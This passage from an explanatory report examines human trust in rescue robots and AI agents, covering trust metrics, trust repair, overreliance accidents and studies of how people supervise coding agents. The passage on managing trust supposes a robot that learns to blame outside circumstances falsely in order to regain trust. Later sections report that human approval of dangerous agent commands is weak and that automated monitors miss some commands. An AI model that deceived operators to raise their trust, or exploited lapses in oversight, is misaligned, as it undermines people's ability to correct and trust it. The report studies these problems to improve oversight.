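Two robots can be equally capable but differ in predictability. One search robot misses a person in one out of twenty occupied rooms, with no pattern. The other misses just as many people, but only those lying behind desks. The second robot is easier to work with because a human searcher knows to check behind desks.

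People can also come to trust a machine that does not improve. *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)* (Tabatabaei, Kostakos and Johal, 2026) describes an experiment by Alzahrani and others in which trust in a small humanoid robot rose over several sessions although its error rate stayed constant. It also describes professional dancers who came to trust an erratic robot as they learned its patterns. Such growth in trust can be reasonable, because a machine is more useful to people who have learned where it fails.

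It is stranger to expect integrity from a robot, which may have no motives. But a firefighter whose robot drives away in the middle of a job will still wonder whose goals it is pursuing, and could not find out from more braking trials. Webb and Hunt leave the values to people, who must keep the robot's goals in line with the team's as the situation changes.

### What affects trust most

*Evolving Trust in Robots* (Hancock, Kessler and colleagues, 2021) is the main attempt to compare the causes of trust in robots. It is a meta-analysis, a study that pools the results of earlier ones. It updated a 2011 analysis and confirmed its three groups of causes, which concern the robot, the person and the setting. *Agent-Based Simulation of Trust Development in Human-Robot Teams* (Kalluri, 2026) used the results to check a computer simulation and lists these correlations. Squaring a factor's correlation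 with trust gives the share of the variation in trust associated with that factor.

| Factor | Correlation with trust | 95% confidence interval | Share of variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot's performance | 0.60 | 0.54 to 0.65 | 36% |
| Robot's attributes, such as transparency | 0.45 | 0.37 to 0.52 | 20% |
| Person's ability | 0.27 | 0.17 to 0.36 | 7% |
| Person's characteristics | 0.22 | 0.14 to 0.30 | 5% |
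| Team | 0.27 | 0.15 to 0.38 | 7% |
| Task | 0.17 | 0.07 to 0.27 | 3% |

The sample size is uncertain. Kalluri gives it once as 69 studies with 7,769 participants and once as 142 studies with 7,458. The second pair is the sum of the rows in Kalluri's table, which would count a study twice if it measured two factors. This could explain the larger number of studies but not the smaller number of participants.

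*Between Fear and Trust* (2022), which concerns older adults and assistive robots, likewise reports that the meta-analysis found that the robot's characteristics affected trust more than the person's did. Personality, culture, expertise and comfort with robots still had a significant influence. People's expectations of the robot's performance and their satisfaction with the interaction, which the 2011 analysis had not included, also had a significant influence.

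Robot performance correlates more strongly with trust than people's personal traits do, but part of this gap may come from how researchers design experiments. An experimenter can make one robot work perfectly and another fail constantly, but cannot change participants' personalities. A factor that varies more will usually show a stronger correlation.

Traits may also matter mainly at the start. In a small experiment reported in *More Than a Feeling*, general tendency to trust correlated at 0.42 with initial trust in a robot and at 0.40 with trust in the first trial. By the second trial the correlation had fallen to 0.20 and was no longer statistically significant. The drop is consistent with experience replacing first impressions, but with so few participants it could be chance.

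A second meta-analysis partly supports the importance of performance. *A Meta-analysis of Vulnerability and Trust in Human-Robot Interaction* (McKenna, Ahmad and colleagues) grouped studies published from 2011 to 2020 by what put the person at risk: relying on a robot of unknown competence, giving it private information, playing a game for money or standing near a large machine. Studies in the first group, which concerned robot performance, were the most likely to show gains in trust. However, a model that compared the groups found no significant relationship. The analysis is therefore better evidence that performance affects trust than that performance matters more than the other risks.

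These findings suggest that the fire department should spend money on a better robot rather than on recruiting firefighters who trust easily. But they only cover how much firefighters trust a robot, and a firefighter can trust one a great deal for poor reasons.

### Questionnaires, behaviour and bodily signals

Researchers measure trust mainly through questionnaires, people's behaviour and bodily signals. *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (Naderi, Shojaei and colleagues, 2025) relied mainly on a 14-item questionnaire, given repeatedly, and also recorded whether people chose to delegate to the robot again. Other researchers record heart rate, sweating, eye movements or electrical activity in the brain, among other signals.

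Each method can mistake something else for trust:

| Measure | Sign of trust | What else could produce it |
|---|---|---|
| Questionnaire | High ratings for competence | A looser idea of "competent" |
| Delegation | Giving the robot a task | Having no other way to get it done |
| Intervention | Few corrections | Being too busy to correct it |
| Heart rate | A small rise when the robot errs | Long experience of emergencies |

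Questionnaires come closest to measuring trust as an attitude, but Webb and Hunt cite work by Chita-Tegmark and others, who found that people disagreed about what some terms meant and had different ideas of what a robot is. A firefighter in a burning corridor also can't stop to fill in a 14-item questionnaire, so Webb and Hunt want measures that don't interrupt the mission.

Behaviour is easier to record during a mission, but it shows reliance, which is not the same as trust. Webb and Hunt suggest that heavy use of a robot with few interventions may indicate strong trust, but an overloaded operator would produce the same record.

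Bodily signals are harder still to interpret. Hergeth and others linked patterns of gaze to trust in automated driving, but Webb and Hunt note that people may look at something for longer because they feel either secure or uncertain. Zhang and others found that people's gaze became more fixed after a robot violated their trust. Webb and Hunt also list heart rate as a possible sign of either trust or danger in the surroundings, so a computer at a fire could not tell from a racing heart which of the two it was detecting.

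One newer measure of trust is how closely a person and a robot move together. Webb, Hunt and others had 22 people each search a space of about 200 square metres with two wheeled robots, and interrupted communications for some of them. One participant whose robot had stopped responding said, "If that was a real gas leak, I'd be dead." Changes in trust, as measured by questionnaire, correlated with how well the person's movements matched those of the robot they used most.

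The researchers think the interruption damaged trust, which made coordination worse. The correlation could also arise because poor coordination damaged trust, or because some people both trust more and coordinate better. The measure is promising because it needs no skin sensors, but it needs testing in a real search, where rubble and locked doors would also affect how people move.

### A score that learns from experience

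A simple mathematical model treats trust as an estimate that a person revises after each success or failure:

trust = a/(a + b)

Successes add to a and failures add to b. The starting values represent what the person believed beforehand. Suppose a searcher starts with a = 2 and b = 2, which gives a trust of 0.5. Each success adds 1 to a, but each failure adds 3 to b, because a bad experience usually affects trust more than a good one. After eight successes and one failure:

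- a = 2 + 8 = 10
- b = 2 + 3 = 5
- trust = 10/15 = 0.67

The robot succeeded in eight of nine attempts, a rate of 0.89. If failures had counted only once, trust would be 10/13, or 0.77. The cautious starting values therefore explain the gap between 0.89 and 0.77, and the extra weight on failures lowers trust further.

In the long run the starting values stop mattering, but the extra weight on failures still lowers trust. If the robot keeps succeeding eight times in nine, every nine attempts add 8 to a and 3 to b, so trust settles near 8/11, or 0.73. A person who weighs failures this heavily will always trust the robot less than its record justifies. Trust also recovers slowly. If the failure came last, trust was 0.83 just before it, and the robot would need 15 successes in a row to regain that level.

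A weight of three is only an example. Citing the 2021 meta-analysis, Kalluri reports that failures reduce trust about 1.5 times as much as successes increase it. With that weight, the searcher's trust after nine attempts would be 10/13.5, or 0.74.

A trust of 0.67 may be reasonable at this stage, because a robot that succeeds in eight of nine attempts could have a true success rate anywhere from about 0.52 to nearly 1. After a thousand attempts, the same gap between trust and the observed success rate would be a mistake. The decision about whether to delegate already accounts for the harm a miss can do, including deaths, so weighing failures more heavily in trust would count that harm twice.

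The formula reproduces an experimental finding by Nesset and others, cited by Tabatabaei and colleagues, that trust falls most after a robot's first failure and less after later ones. With a = 2 and b = 2, a first failure lowers trust from 0.50 to 0.29, and a second lowers it only to 0.20. But the formula gives the same final figure whatever order the successes and failures come in. It also does not account for why the robot failed, so a robot that broke down and a robot that refused to help would have the same score.

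An accurate trust score does not measure whether the trust is deserved. In Kalluri's simulation, average trust was highest (73.2) in a scenario where the robot was unreliable and only 33.4 per cent of tasks succeeded, and lowest (38.2) in the most productive scenario. These results follow from the rules Kalluri wrote, and the simulation matched the meta-analysis within its confidence intervals on only four of eight factors. The results do not show how often real teams behave this way, but they are a reason to measure the mismatch between actual and deserved trust.

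### Miscalibration as lost reward

Henrique and Santos (2025), in *Dynamic Trust Calibration Using Contextual Bandits*, measure the mismatch by what it costs. A team earns a reward for each good decision, and its trust is miscalibrated to the extent that it earns less than it could have:

T = best possible reward − reward the team earned

A team with perfectly calibrated trust has T = 0. Calculating T requires knowing how each decision turned out, so it describes only past decisions. To help with the next decision, Henrique and Santos use a contextual bandit, an algorithm that learns which option to choose by trying them and seeing some information before each choice. In their method, the options are the possible answers, and the information includes the facts of the case and everyone's opinions.

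The method has four steps:

1. The person and the AI system each give an opinion, and the team reaches a provisional answer.
2. The algorithm uses these opinions and the facts of the case to estimate the best answer.
3. It marks an opinion as one to trust if it agrees with that estimate, and as one to distrust if it does not.
4. When the outcome is known, the algorithm adjusts its future estimates.

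Henrique and Santos ran the method on records from three earlier studies, in which people had predicted whether speed daters would want to meet again, whether released defendants would break their terms, and whether growths in the bowel were of a particular type. The bowel study involved 21 endoscopists and 8,619 diagnoses. A correct diagnosis earned one point and a wrong one lost a point. The doctors alone scored 5,229 (80 per cent accuracy), the AI alone 6,303 (87 per cent), the doctors after seeing the AI's advice 5,979 (85 per cent), and the best algorithm about 7,858 (96 per cent). T fell from 2,640 to about 761.

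Henrique and Santos report gains of 10 to 38 per cent across the three sets of records. These figures use the best of three algorithms for each set, which was a different one each time. On the bowel data, one of the other two algorithms did worse than the doctors alone. A hospital would have to choose its algorithm before seeing the results, so it should expect a smaller gain unless it had good earlier data to guide the choice.

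No doctor saw the algorithm's advice either, and doctors might distrust it too. The method also measures trust by reliance, which leaves out what people think. It counts every avoidable error as miscalibrated trust, even when the doctor and the AI agreed on the wrong answer and the doctor had no obvious reason to doubt it. T is therefore a good measure of how much better a team could do, but a less exact measure of trust.

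The search robot would raise a further difficulty because the algorithm needs to learn the outcome of each decision promptly. If the searcher trusts a report that a room is empty and walks past, nobody may find out for hours whether the report was right. Feedback would come mostly from rooms that somebody checked, and those are likely to be the ones where people already doubted the robot's report.

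### Repairing trust after a failure

Trust can fall even when a robot makes the right choice. In *When Robots Say No* (Webb, Huang and colleagues, 2025), 38 people each played a firefighting game of about 20 minutes with a robot partner. Some fires needed both of them. Halfway through, the robot declined to help for 30 seconds because it was guiding someone out of the building, though the player could not see this happening. Nineteen players got only the message "I'm busy", while the other 19 learned that the robot had to help someone evacuate first. Players repeatedly rated their trust from 1 to 10 during the game.

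| Message | Before the refusal | Just after | At the end | Lost trust regained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I'm busy" | 8.11 | 4.26 | 6.21 | 51% |
| Reason given | 7.95 | 4.74 | 7.89 | 98% |

The explanation did little to soften the initial drop. Its benefit appeared later, and by the end the difference between the groups was statistically significant (p = 0.026). This may be because players reacted to the refusal at once and only later thought about whether it was justified.

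The longer questionnaire, which players filled in before and after the game, gave a different result. Scores fell by 6.35 points in the "I'm busy" group and by 5.79 in the group that got a reason. Webb and colleagues emphasise that only the first fall was statistically significant, but the two differ by only 0.56 points, which is little evidence that the explanation helped. The same players' trust therefore seemed to recover almost completely when measured by the question in the game, but hardly at all when measured by the questionnaire. The question may have measured trust at that moment, while the questionnaire covered a broader opinion of the robot. Players also had to use the robot for some fires whatever they thought of it, so their behaviour could not show whether their trust had recovered.

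Apologies can also help restore trust. Naderi and colleagues had 30 people work with a four-legged robot on two tasks based on construction work, fetching bricks and counting them. After a failure, the robot showed a sad face, apologised and asked for a second chance. People regained 44 per cent of their lost trust in the fetching task and 38 per cent in the counting task. Some of that trust might have returned anyway, since players in the firefighting game regained half of their lost trust without an explanation.

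In the "three strikes" experiment, Esterwood and Robert had a robot violate people's trust several times and respond with an apology, a denial, an explanation or a promise. After three violations, none of the four responses had fully restored the robot's trustworthiness, according to Kalluri. Webb and colleagues point out that the next violation may have come before trust had time to recover. In their own game, the explanation had little effect at first, which supports this. The three strikes experiment is good evidence that words cannot quickly offset repeated failures, but it does not show that trust is permanently lost after the third.

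Tabatabaei and colleagues cite one study in which a robot's promise to do better raised trust more than an explanation did, and another in which a robot that promised and then failed again lost more trust than one that had said nothing. The formula for trust cannot represent this extra loss, because it treats a broken promise like any other failure.

Tabatabaei and colleagues tested whether it helps for a robot to acknowledge its failures. Each of their 54 participants solved six shape puzzles with a one-armed robot, which failed on the second, fourth and sixth. It froze for 15 seconds, put a piece in the wrong place, or closed its gripper too loosely and carried on with nothing in it. Eighteen people saw the same failure three times, and 36 saw all three kinds. Everyone saw three responses:

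- The robot carried on as if nothing had happened.
- It said that something might have gone wrong, apologised and asked the person to fix anything that needed fixing.
- It said exactly what had gone wrong and apologised, and it also corrected a misplaced or dropped piece.

Average trust fell from 6.66 out of 7 before any failure to 5.69 after the first. Whether later failures were of the same kind or different kinds had no significant effect on trust (p = 0.36). People rated the robot as less intelligent after a second failure of a new kind, but that difference had disappeared by the third failure.

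Acknowledging a failure clearly affected trust (p < 0.001). When the robot misplaced or failed to grip a piece, people trusted it more if it admitted a problem than if it carried on. An exact account followed by a correction did not earn significantly more trust than a vague admission. After the robot froze, no response made a significant difference, perhaps because people could see that it had started moving again.

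Both admissions came with an apology, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of the apology from that of the information. The difference matters for calibration because a robot deserves more trust if it can detect its own mistakes, but not if it is merely polite. A robot that detects its own mistakes is also more useful, because its partner can watch it less closely.

### Swift trust and enough trust

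Emergency crews often have no time to build trust slowly. Meyerson and others introduced swift trust in 1996 to describe how temporary groups work together before their members know one another. Members extend trust provisionally and revise it as they work. Webb and Hunt apply the idea to firefighters who meet an unfamiliar robot at the scene.

Swift trust must come from sources other than experience with the partner. Haring and others, whom Webb and Hunt cite, list the surroundings, a person's general tendency to trust, surface cues such as appearance, and "imported information", the knowledge people bring with them. A firefighter may trust an unfamiliar robot because the fire service supplied or certified it. In the formula, this information sets the starting values of a and b. A firefighter with a = 20 and b = 20 begins at 0.5, like the searcher with a = 2 and b = 2, but eight successes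 and one failure raise this firefighter's trust only to 28/51, or 0.55. Imported information can therefore make trust slow to respond to what the robot does, which is dangerous if the robot was certified only in lighter smoke than it now faces.

Webb and Hunt argue that much research treats trust as something to repair after an obvious failure, but that trust also shifts gradually during ordinary work, as does the amount of trust a task needs. They propose trust satisficing, which means keeping trust good enough for the task at hand. To satisfice is to settle for an adequate option instead of seeking the best one.

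Under the proposal, the team measures its trust in the robot before the mission and agrees when the robot's level of autonomy will change. During the mission, computers estimate trust from behaviour, bodily signals and communication patterns. Each robot keeps separate estimates of how far its partners trust it and how far it should trust them. Afterwards, the team examines the records and considers whether different actions would have worked better.

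If trust falls short of what a task needs, the team can raise trust or lower the requirement. Suppose the searcher's trust is 0.67. Mapping an empty floor might need only 0.5, so the robot can carry on alone, but pushing open a door near a trapped person might need 0.8. The robot could then try to persuade the searcher that it is competent, or propose the push and wait for the operator's approval. Asking for approval reduces the robot's autonomy, so the task requires less trust. Webb and Hunt also want robots to hand over morally difficult choices, such as whether to continue a search or help a civilian, however much the team trusts them.

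Lowering autonomy is the most persuasive part of the proposal because it works even if nobody knows why trust is low. However, it takes up the operator's time, and may do so when the operator has least to spare. It also depends on detecting that trust is low, and Webb and Hunt acknowledge that the evidence for their measures needs strengthening. They have tested parts of the scheme, such as the movement measure, but present the whole as an outline.

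Enough trust is also a different goal from Lee and See's. A crew that likes its robot may trust it enough to send it through a door that the robot cannot open safely. Webb and Hunt allow for this by including "trust dampening", in which a robot warns its partners that a task may exceed its abilities. Dampening requires an estimate of what the robot can do in the current conditions. That estimate has to come from assurance evidence and from monitors that detect when conditions have changed, because measuring the crew's feelings cannot provide it.

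### Whether managing trust is manipulation

A robot that estimates its operator's trust and then chooses whatever actions will raise it could end up manipulating the operator. In *Trust in AI*, a talk at a National Academies workshop, Hancock (2021) warned that people could use his group's model of trust in AI to increase trust "even in Malevolent Systems".

Research on trust repair gives this worry some support. Webb and colleagues describe an experiment by Bai and Chen in which a robot departed from a person's directions and then gave different reasons for doing so. Blaming outside circumstances repaired trust most, and admitting a failure of integrity repaired it least. Webb and Hunt suggest that a system could rank its responses by how well they have worked in experiments. A robot that did this without regard to the truth would learn to blame outside circumstances even when they weren't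 the cause.

Naderi and colleagues' results are consistent with this. Most of the recovery in trust after the apology came from questionnaire items about interaction and communication, while ratings of competence recovered only in part. The sad face may have made people like working with the robot more, but it gave them no new evidence that the robot could count bricks correctly.

Yet a robot that does not try to manage trust can also mislead people. In the firefighting game, the robot was right to help the person evacuate. Players who read only "I'm busy" could not know that, and their trust fell further than the robot's conduct deserved. The explanation was true, and it corrected a mistaken impression.

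Honest trust management therefore depends on what the designers aim for. If they score the robot on how much people trust it, they reward any message that raises trust, true or false. If they score it on lost reward, as Henrique and Santos do, a message succeeds only when it leads to better decisions, so even a warning that lowers trust can succeed. The fire department can then also check after a mission whether the robot's explanations were true, and whether crews relied on it more where it was right and less where it was wrong.

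A system that managed trust in the way Webb and Hunt describe would record where firefighters look, their heart rates and how often they overrule the robot. It would also keep an estimate of how trustworthy each firefighter is. Firefighters who cannot see or challenge that estimate have reason to object to it, even if it improves the search.

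## What happens when people rely on a machine too much

After a search robot has judged 200 rooms correctly, its operator will start to spend less time watching the robot and more on something else, such as the radio or a second robot. The robot is there to free up that time. But the operator then knows less about where the robot is and what it has seen, gets less practice at steering it, and still has to take over when the robot meets something it cannot handle. Researchers call this an out-of-the-loop failure.

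### Bainbridge's ironies

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), a paper on industrial plants and flight decks, explains why it is so hard for operators to take over from a machine. Designers who think operators are unreliable automate as much as they can, which leaves operators with the tasks that were too difficult to automate. Operators must also check that the machine is working, even though the company installed it because it does the job better than a person.

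When people rely on a machine too much, their attention declines first. Bainbridge cites experiments showing that even highly motivated people cannot pay attention for more than about half an hour to a display on which little happens. Making them keep a log does not solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

People who rely too much on a machine also lose awareness of the situation. Operators who ran a plant by hand would arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing, but someone who has to take over in seconds has no time for that. Skills fade too, so an expert who has only watched for years may handle the controls like a beginner and be unable to tell whether the plant is malfunctioning or the last correction was clumsy. Yet operators usually take over because something has gone wrong, which requires more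 skill than normal running does.

Automatic control can also hide a developing fault by correcting for it, so the readings look normal until the fault is too large to correct. A search robot with a failing wheel motor might steer against the drag, and its operator would see nothing odd until the robot could no longer turn. Bainbridge's last irony is that the most successful systems, which rarely need a person to step in, may need the most spending on training.

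The 2014 meta-analysis by Onnasch and others quantified both sides of this tradeoff by averaging Kendall's tau, a correlation between rankings that runs from −1 to +1, across experiments.

| Measure | Experiments | Correlation with degree of automation |
|---|---|---|
| Routine performance | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance by hand after the automation failed | 9 | −0.34 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |
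| Workload, as people rated it | 12 | −0.24 |

More automation was associated with better performance in routine conditions and worse performance after the automation failed. The National Academies call this pattern the "lumberjack effect", after the saying that taller trees fall farther. The workload result fell just short of statistical significance.

The damage was greatest when the machine went from analysing information to choosing the action. In experiments that included this change, the correlation with performance after a failure was −0.90, though only two of them appear to have tested a return to manual control. If the result holds, operators will be better prepared for a breakdown if the robot marks warm spots on a map and lets them pick the next room than if it picks the room itself.

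Most of the participants were students doing simple tasks, so Jamieson and Skraaning's doubts about complex work apply here as well. Evidence from driving studies is also more mixed. Vasta and Biondi (2025), in *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload*, report that some earlier studies found that drivers looked away from the road much more when the car was partly driving itself, while other studies did not.

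### Why a more reliable machine can fail worse

As a system becomes more autonomous and more reliable, the people overseeing it become less aware of what is happening and less able to take over. Endsley named this the "automation conundrum" in *From Here to Autonomy* (2017). The remaining failures are also likely to be more unusual, since engineers fix the common ones first.

Relying on a machine too much can cancel out most of the benefit of making it more accurate. Suppose a search robot misjudges 50 rooms in 1,000, and the searcher, who knows it is fallible, catches 80 per cent of the mistakes, so ten go unnoticed. A better robot misjudges only 10 rooms in 1,000, but the searcher has stopped paying attention and catches just 10 per cent of the mistakes, so nine go unnoticed.

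Each failure has become much more dangerous, because the chance that nobody notices it has risen from 20 to 90 per cent. The total number of unnoticed mistakes still fell slightly. It would have risen if the new robot had misjudged 17 rooms, a threefold improvement, because about 15 of those mistakes would have gone unnoticed. With these figures, the robot's errors have to fall by a factor of more than 4.5 before the team gains anything. A more reliable robot can still help despite the conundrum, but a department that tests the robot alone will overestimate the benefit of buying it.

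### The evacuation experiment

People sometimes rely on a machine that has just performed badly in front of them. *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* (Robinette and colleagues, Georgia Tech, 2016) reported the best-known case. A guide robot led each participant to a conference room to fill in a survey. For half of them, it went into the wrong room and circled before finding the right one. A fire alarm later sounded for all the participants, and artificial smoke filled the corridor. When they came out, the robot directed them to an exit they had not used, although they could have left by the door they came in through.

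All 26 followed the robot, including the 13 who had seen it get lost a few minutes earlier.

Smaller variants of the experiment brought the total to 42 volunteers, according to TechRadar's *In an emergency, humans are too trusting of robots*. Some heard beforehand that the robot had broken down, and followed it anyway. Only mistakes during the emergency itself put people off. Even then, some went where the robot pointed, towards a dark room blocked by furniture, and most did not take the safe route back to the entrance.

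The researchers offered several explanations besides misplaced trust. According to the Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?*, participants may have sensed that they were in no danger, wanted to be polite, or thought they had to follow the robot to finish the study. As young students, they may also trust technology more than most people do. CBS News reported another explanation, that people saw the robot as an authority figure. It also reported that people were less willing to trust a faulty robot in simulations without an emergency, which suggests that stress affects trust.

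Following the robot may also have been reasonable. A machine built to guide evacuations might know where the fire is, and getting lost on the way to a meeting is weak evidence that it doesn't. Following it to the dark room is harder to justify, but few people faced that choice. The experiment shows that one poor performance does not stop people from relying on a robot in an apparent emergency. It does not show that they rely on robots more than on other sources of directions, because no group was given a human guide or a lit arrow in the same smoke.

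### Two fatal accidents

Patriot is a US air-defence system that can identify and engage targets automatically. On 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado returning to base and killed both crew. On 2 April a Patriot missile shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot. The British Ministry of Defence's board of inquiry reported on the Tornado in 2004, and a Defense Science Board task force reported on Patriot's performance in 2005.

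On 18 March 2018, in Tempe, Arizona, an Uber test car in self-driving mode hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across the road at night. The US National Transportation Safety Board published its findings on the crash in 2019.

| | Patriot and the Tornado | Uber test car |
|---|---|---|
| Machine | Classified the aircraft as a missile that homes in on radar, using criteria too broad for the threat in Iraq | Detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, but never identified her as a pedestrian and discarded her earlier path each time it reclassified her |
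| Interface | The crew had no link to the wider air picture, because their communications equipment had not arrived, and the Tornado's friend-or-foe signal was not working | By design, the car held back emergency braking for one second to avoid false alarms, and it sounded a warning only 0.2 seconds before impact |
| Human monitoring | The crew had about a minute and accepted the classification; their training had covered generic threats, not false alarms | The operator was watching a video on a phone; Uber had cut the crew from two people to one and seldom checked what operators did |

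Inattention explains much of the second accident but little of the first. The safety board concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid Herzberg or hit her at a lower speed. The car had been driving itself for only 19 minutes, less than Bainbridge's half-hour limit, so the limits of human vigilance do not fully excuse the operator. They are still a reason to fault Uber's design, which relied on one bored person as the main protection against a known weakness. Uber had also disabled the Volvo's own emergency braking while Uber's system was driving.

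The Patriot crew, by contrast, were watching. They relied too much on the machine in that they accepted its answer, but they had almost nothing to check it against. The task force found that Patriot operated largely automatically and that operators learned to trust the software. That suits a heavy missile attack, but in Iraq, Patriot engaged nine ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. If the system had mistaken one sortie in 10,000 for a missile, about three in ten of its missile reports would have been false. A crew could not have judged how far to trust a report without knowing that ratio, however closely they watched the screen.

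### How people supervise AI agents

The largest body of recent evidence on supervision comes from coding agents, AI programs that write software and run commands on a user's computer. Many of them ask permission before each command. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), by the AI company Anthropic, analyses how people use Claude Code, a coding agent the company sells. People with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent act without any approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, rising to over 40 per cent by 750 sessions. Over a similar range of experience, the share of turns (stretches of work between a user's messages) that users interrupted rose from 5 to about 9 per cent.

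Anthropic reads this as a change of method, in which experienced users stop approving each step and instead intervene when something goes wrong, which would be sensible supervision. Dhanorkar and Passi (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, give this reading some support. They interviewed 17 experienced developers, who supervised agents by setting limits in advance, planning with them and watching them work, as well as by reviewing the result.

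The interruption figures are weaker evidence than they look. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that experienced users do not step in much more often. Many interruptions are also not supervision. Users supplied missing context or a correction in 32 per cent of them, but 17 per cent came because the agent was slow or doing too much, and 7 per cent because the user already had enough help. If that mix holds for experienced users, they correct or inform the agent in about 3 of every 100 turns. Anthropic notes in a footnote that these users may also attempt harder tasks, which need more input.

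Another Anthropic study, *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), links delegation with success. Each message from an expert led the agent to take about 12 actions, compared with 5 for a novice. Novices had verified success in 15 per cent of their sessions, while people with intermediate skill or better had it in 28 to 33 per cent. An AI model judged both expertise and success from the same transcripts, so a session that went smoothly may have made its user look more expert.

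None of this reveals whether people catch the mistakes that matter. Two experiments from 2026 tested that directly, and people did badly in both.

In the larger study, reported in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), 1,053 paid testers used a coding agent, and the researchers replaced one routine permission request with a plainly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6 per cent) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests. The testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose, so people at work may do better. But in ordinary use people approve 97 per cent of permission requests, so there is little sign that they read them closely.

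In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people programming tasks with an agent whose code was sometimes correct, sometimes visibly broken and sometimes wrong in a way that passed the available tests. People readily noticed the visible failures but often missed the silent ones while feeling highly confident, because they ran generic checks that could not have exposed the fault. One person in the researchers' earlier interviews said, "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless."

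People who carefully check one part of a machine's work can still neglect another. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of an agent's code, 61 per cent still often approved some type of action without a close look. This matters because a command can delete data without leaving any trace in the code. Approving without looking was more common among developers who knew of security incidents, so awareness of the danger is evidently not enough to prevent it. This may be because heavy users both hear of more incidents and face more requests.

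Approving fewer actions individually is therefore reasonable, since each approval achieves little. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) warns that repeated approval may reflect fatigue or deadlines rather than growing trust. Interrupting the agent more often makes up for fewer approvals only when a person can see the failure. People will notice an agent that crashes, but not one that quietly does the wrong thing or a search robot that reports an occupied room as empty.

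### Which remedies work

**Periods of manual control** address fading skills. Bainbridge suggested that operators work by hand briefly each shift, or practice on a simulator where that is impractical. The National Academies found that alternating between manual and automated control helps people retain skills and stay engaged. Simulators can't reproduce faults nobody has thought of, so Bainbridge wanted training to teach general problem-solving strategies. A fire department could have operators steer the robot by hand through one floor of every drill, and sometimes disable a sensor without telling them which.

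**Intermediate automation** leaves some of the decisions to the person. The meta-analysis favours this where a person's failure to take over would have serious consequences, but found no level of automation that had benefits without drawbacks. The National Academies are less hopeful, concluding that intermediate levels improve situation awareness compared with full automation, but generally not enough to solve the problem.

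Alerts suit human attention better, since people respond to failures they can see. Bainbridge's rule was that "automatic systems should fail obviously". An alert must come early enough to act on, which Uber's did not, and somebody has to notice when the alarm itself is broken. The National Academies point out a similar limit of more transparent displays, which help only once the person is looking at them.

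**Deliberate friction**, such as a required approval, is the remedy companies turn to most readily, but its usual form is the least effective. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files. In 80 of them, the user had let the agent act without asking, often to avoid hundreds of approval requests in a session. In 31, the request gave the user too little information, for instance by naming a script without showing what it would do.

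Asking people fewer, more meaningful questions may work better. Claude Code users reject 39 per cent of the plans the agent proposes but only 3 per cent of individual permission requests. Plans are partly a matter of taste, so the gap does not prove that people read them more closely, but people clearly engage with them. *Let the Agent Do It?* proposes that each request show whether the action can be undone. In a survey by Wu and colleagues, more than half of the responses about what would justify more autonomy asked for agents that were bounded, observable or reversible. Limits and an undo button also have the advantage of working when nobody is paying attention.

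A machine can also do the routine checking. In the experiment with 1,053 testers, an automated check blocked 89 per cent of the dangerous commands and did not get worse during a session. Anthropic made this check the default for most individual and team plans in August 2026. The company was testing its own product, however, and it did not report how often the check blocked harmless commands in this experiment, which can happen more often when a check blocks more commands overall. The check missed about one dangerous command in nine, and users who stop reading commands because the check is good will not catch the ones it misses. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

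A department can at least measure how attentive its people are. Bainbridge warned against making a machine fail more often to keep operators alert, because they would stop trusting it. The tester experiment avoided this by changing only the text on the screen. In a drill, an instructor could likewise put a dummy in a room, mark the room as empty on the operator's tablet, and count how often anyone questions it.

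### Rejecting a machine that would have done better

People can also rely on a machine too little. Bainbridge knew of an automated plant where managers had to be present at night, or the operators would switch the process to manual. She also cited a study by Ephrath in which computer help made performance worse, because the operator still made every decision and also had to check the computer.

Insisting on human review can have the same effect. In Anthropic's experiment, the automated check blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, including 800 that the testers approved. A company that relied on human approval alone, believing that a person is always safer, would have let those 800 through. The testers blocked only 6 commands that the check missed, so using both would have caught 943.

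Under-reliance is harder to see than over-reliance. When a robot misses a victim, there is an investigation. But when a crew searches a floor by hand because it dislikes the robot, and reaches a victim on the next floor four minutes late, investigators will probably attribute the delay to smoke. Similarly, if fighter pilots' early resistance had kept automatic ground-collision avoidance out of the F-16, the crashes the system has since prevented would have looked like ordinary accidents. A fire department that wants to know whether its crews rely on robots too much or too little has to record both the rooms they wrongly skipped and the correct reports they rechecked.

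## Robots that need no operator training

A fire department that wants its crews to catch a robot's mistakes would normally train them. Some developers promise a robot that anyone can use immediately. They say people need no training to operate it, because they can talk to it as they would to a colleague. They also say people don't need to teach it the task, because it can already work in unfamiliar buildings.

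A robot that needs no operator training may still need site preparation, and vice versa. For example, one search robot might obey ordinary speech but need an engineer to map every building first, while another might search any building unaided but have a control console that takes a week to learn.

A robot that needs no operator training saves money and time. If a department has 200 firefighters and its robot requires an eight-hour course, the department pays for 1,600 hours of training before the robot's first fire, and for more whenever it hires people or changes models. Controlling the robot by speech also leaves the operator's hands and eyes free. In a large emergency, the people nearest the robot may be a crew from another town or a trapped office worker, and none of them will have taken the course. Webb and Hunt recommend preparing a team before a mission, but they accept that some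 of this preparation is unlikely to be feasible when people must work with an unfamiliar robot.

### The Army's JUDI system

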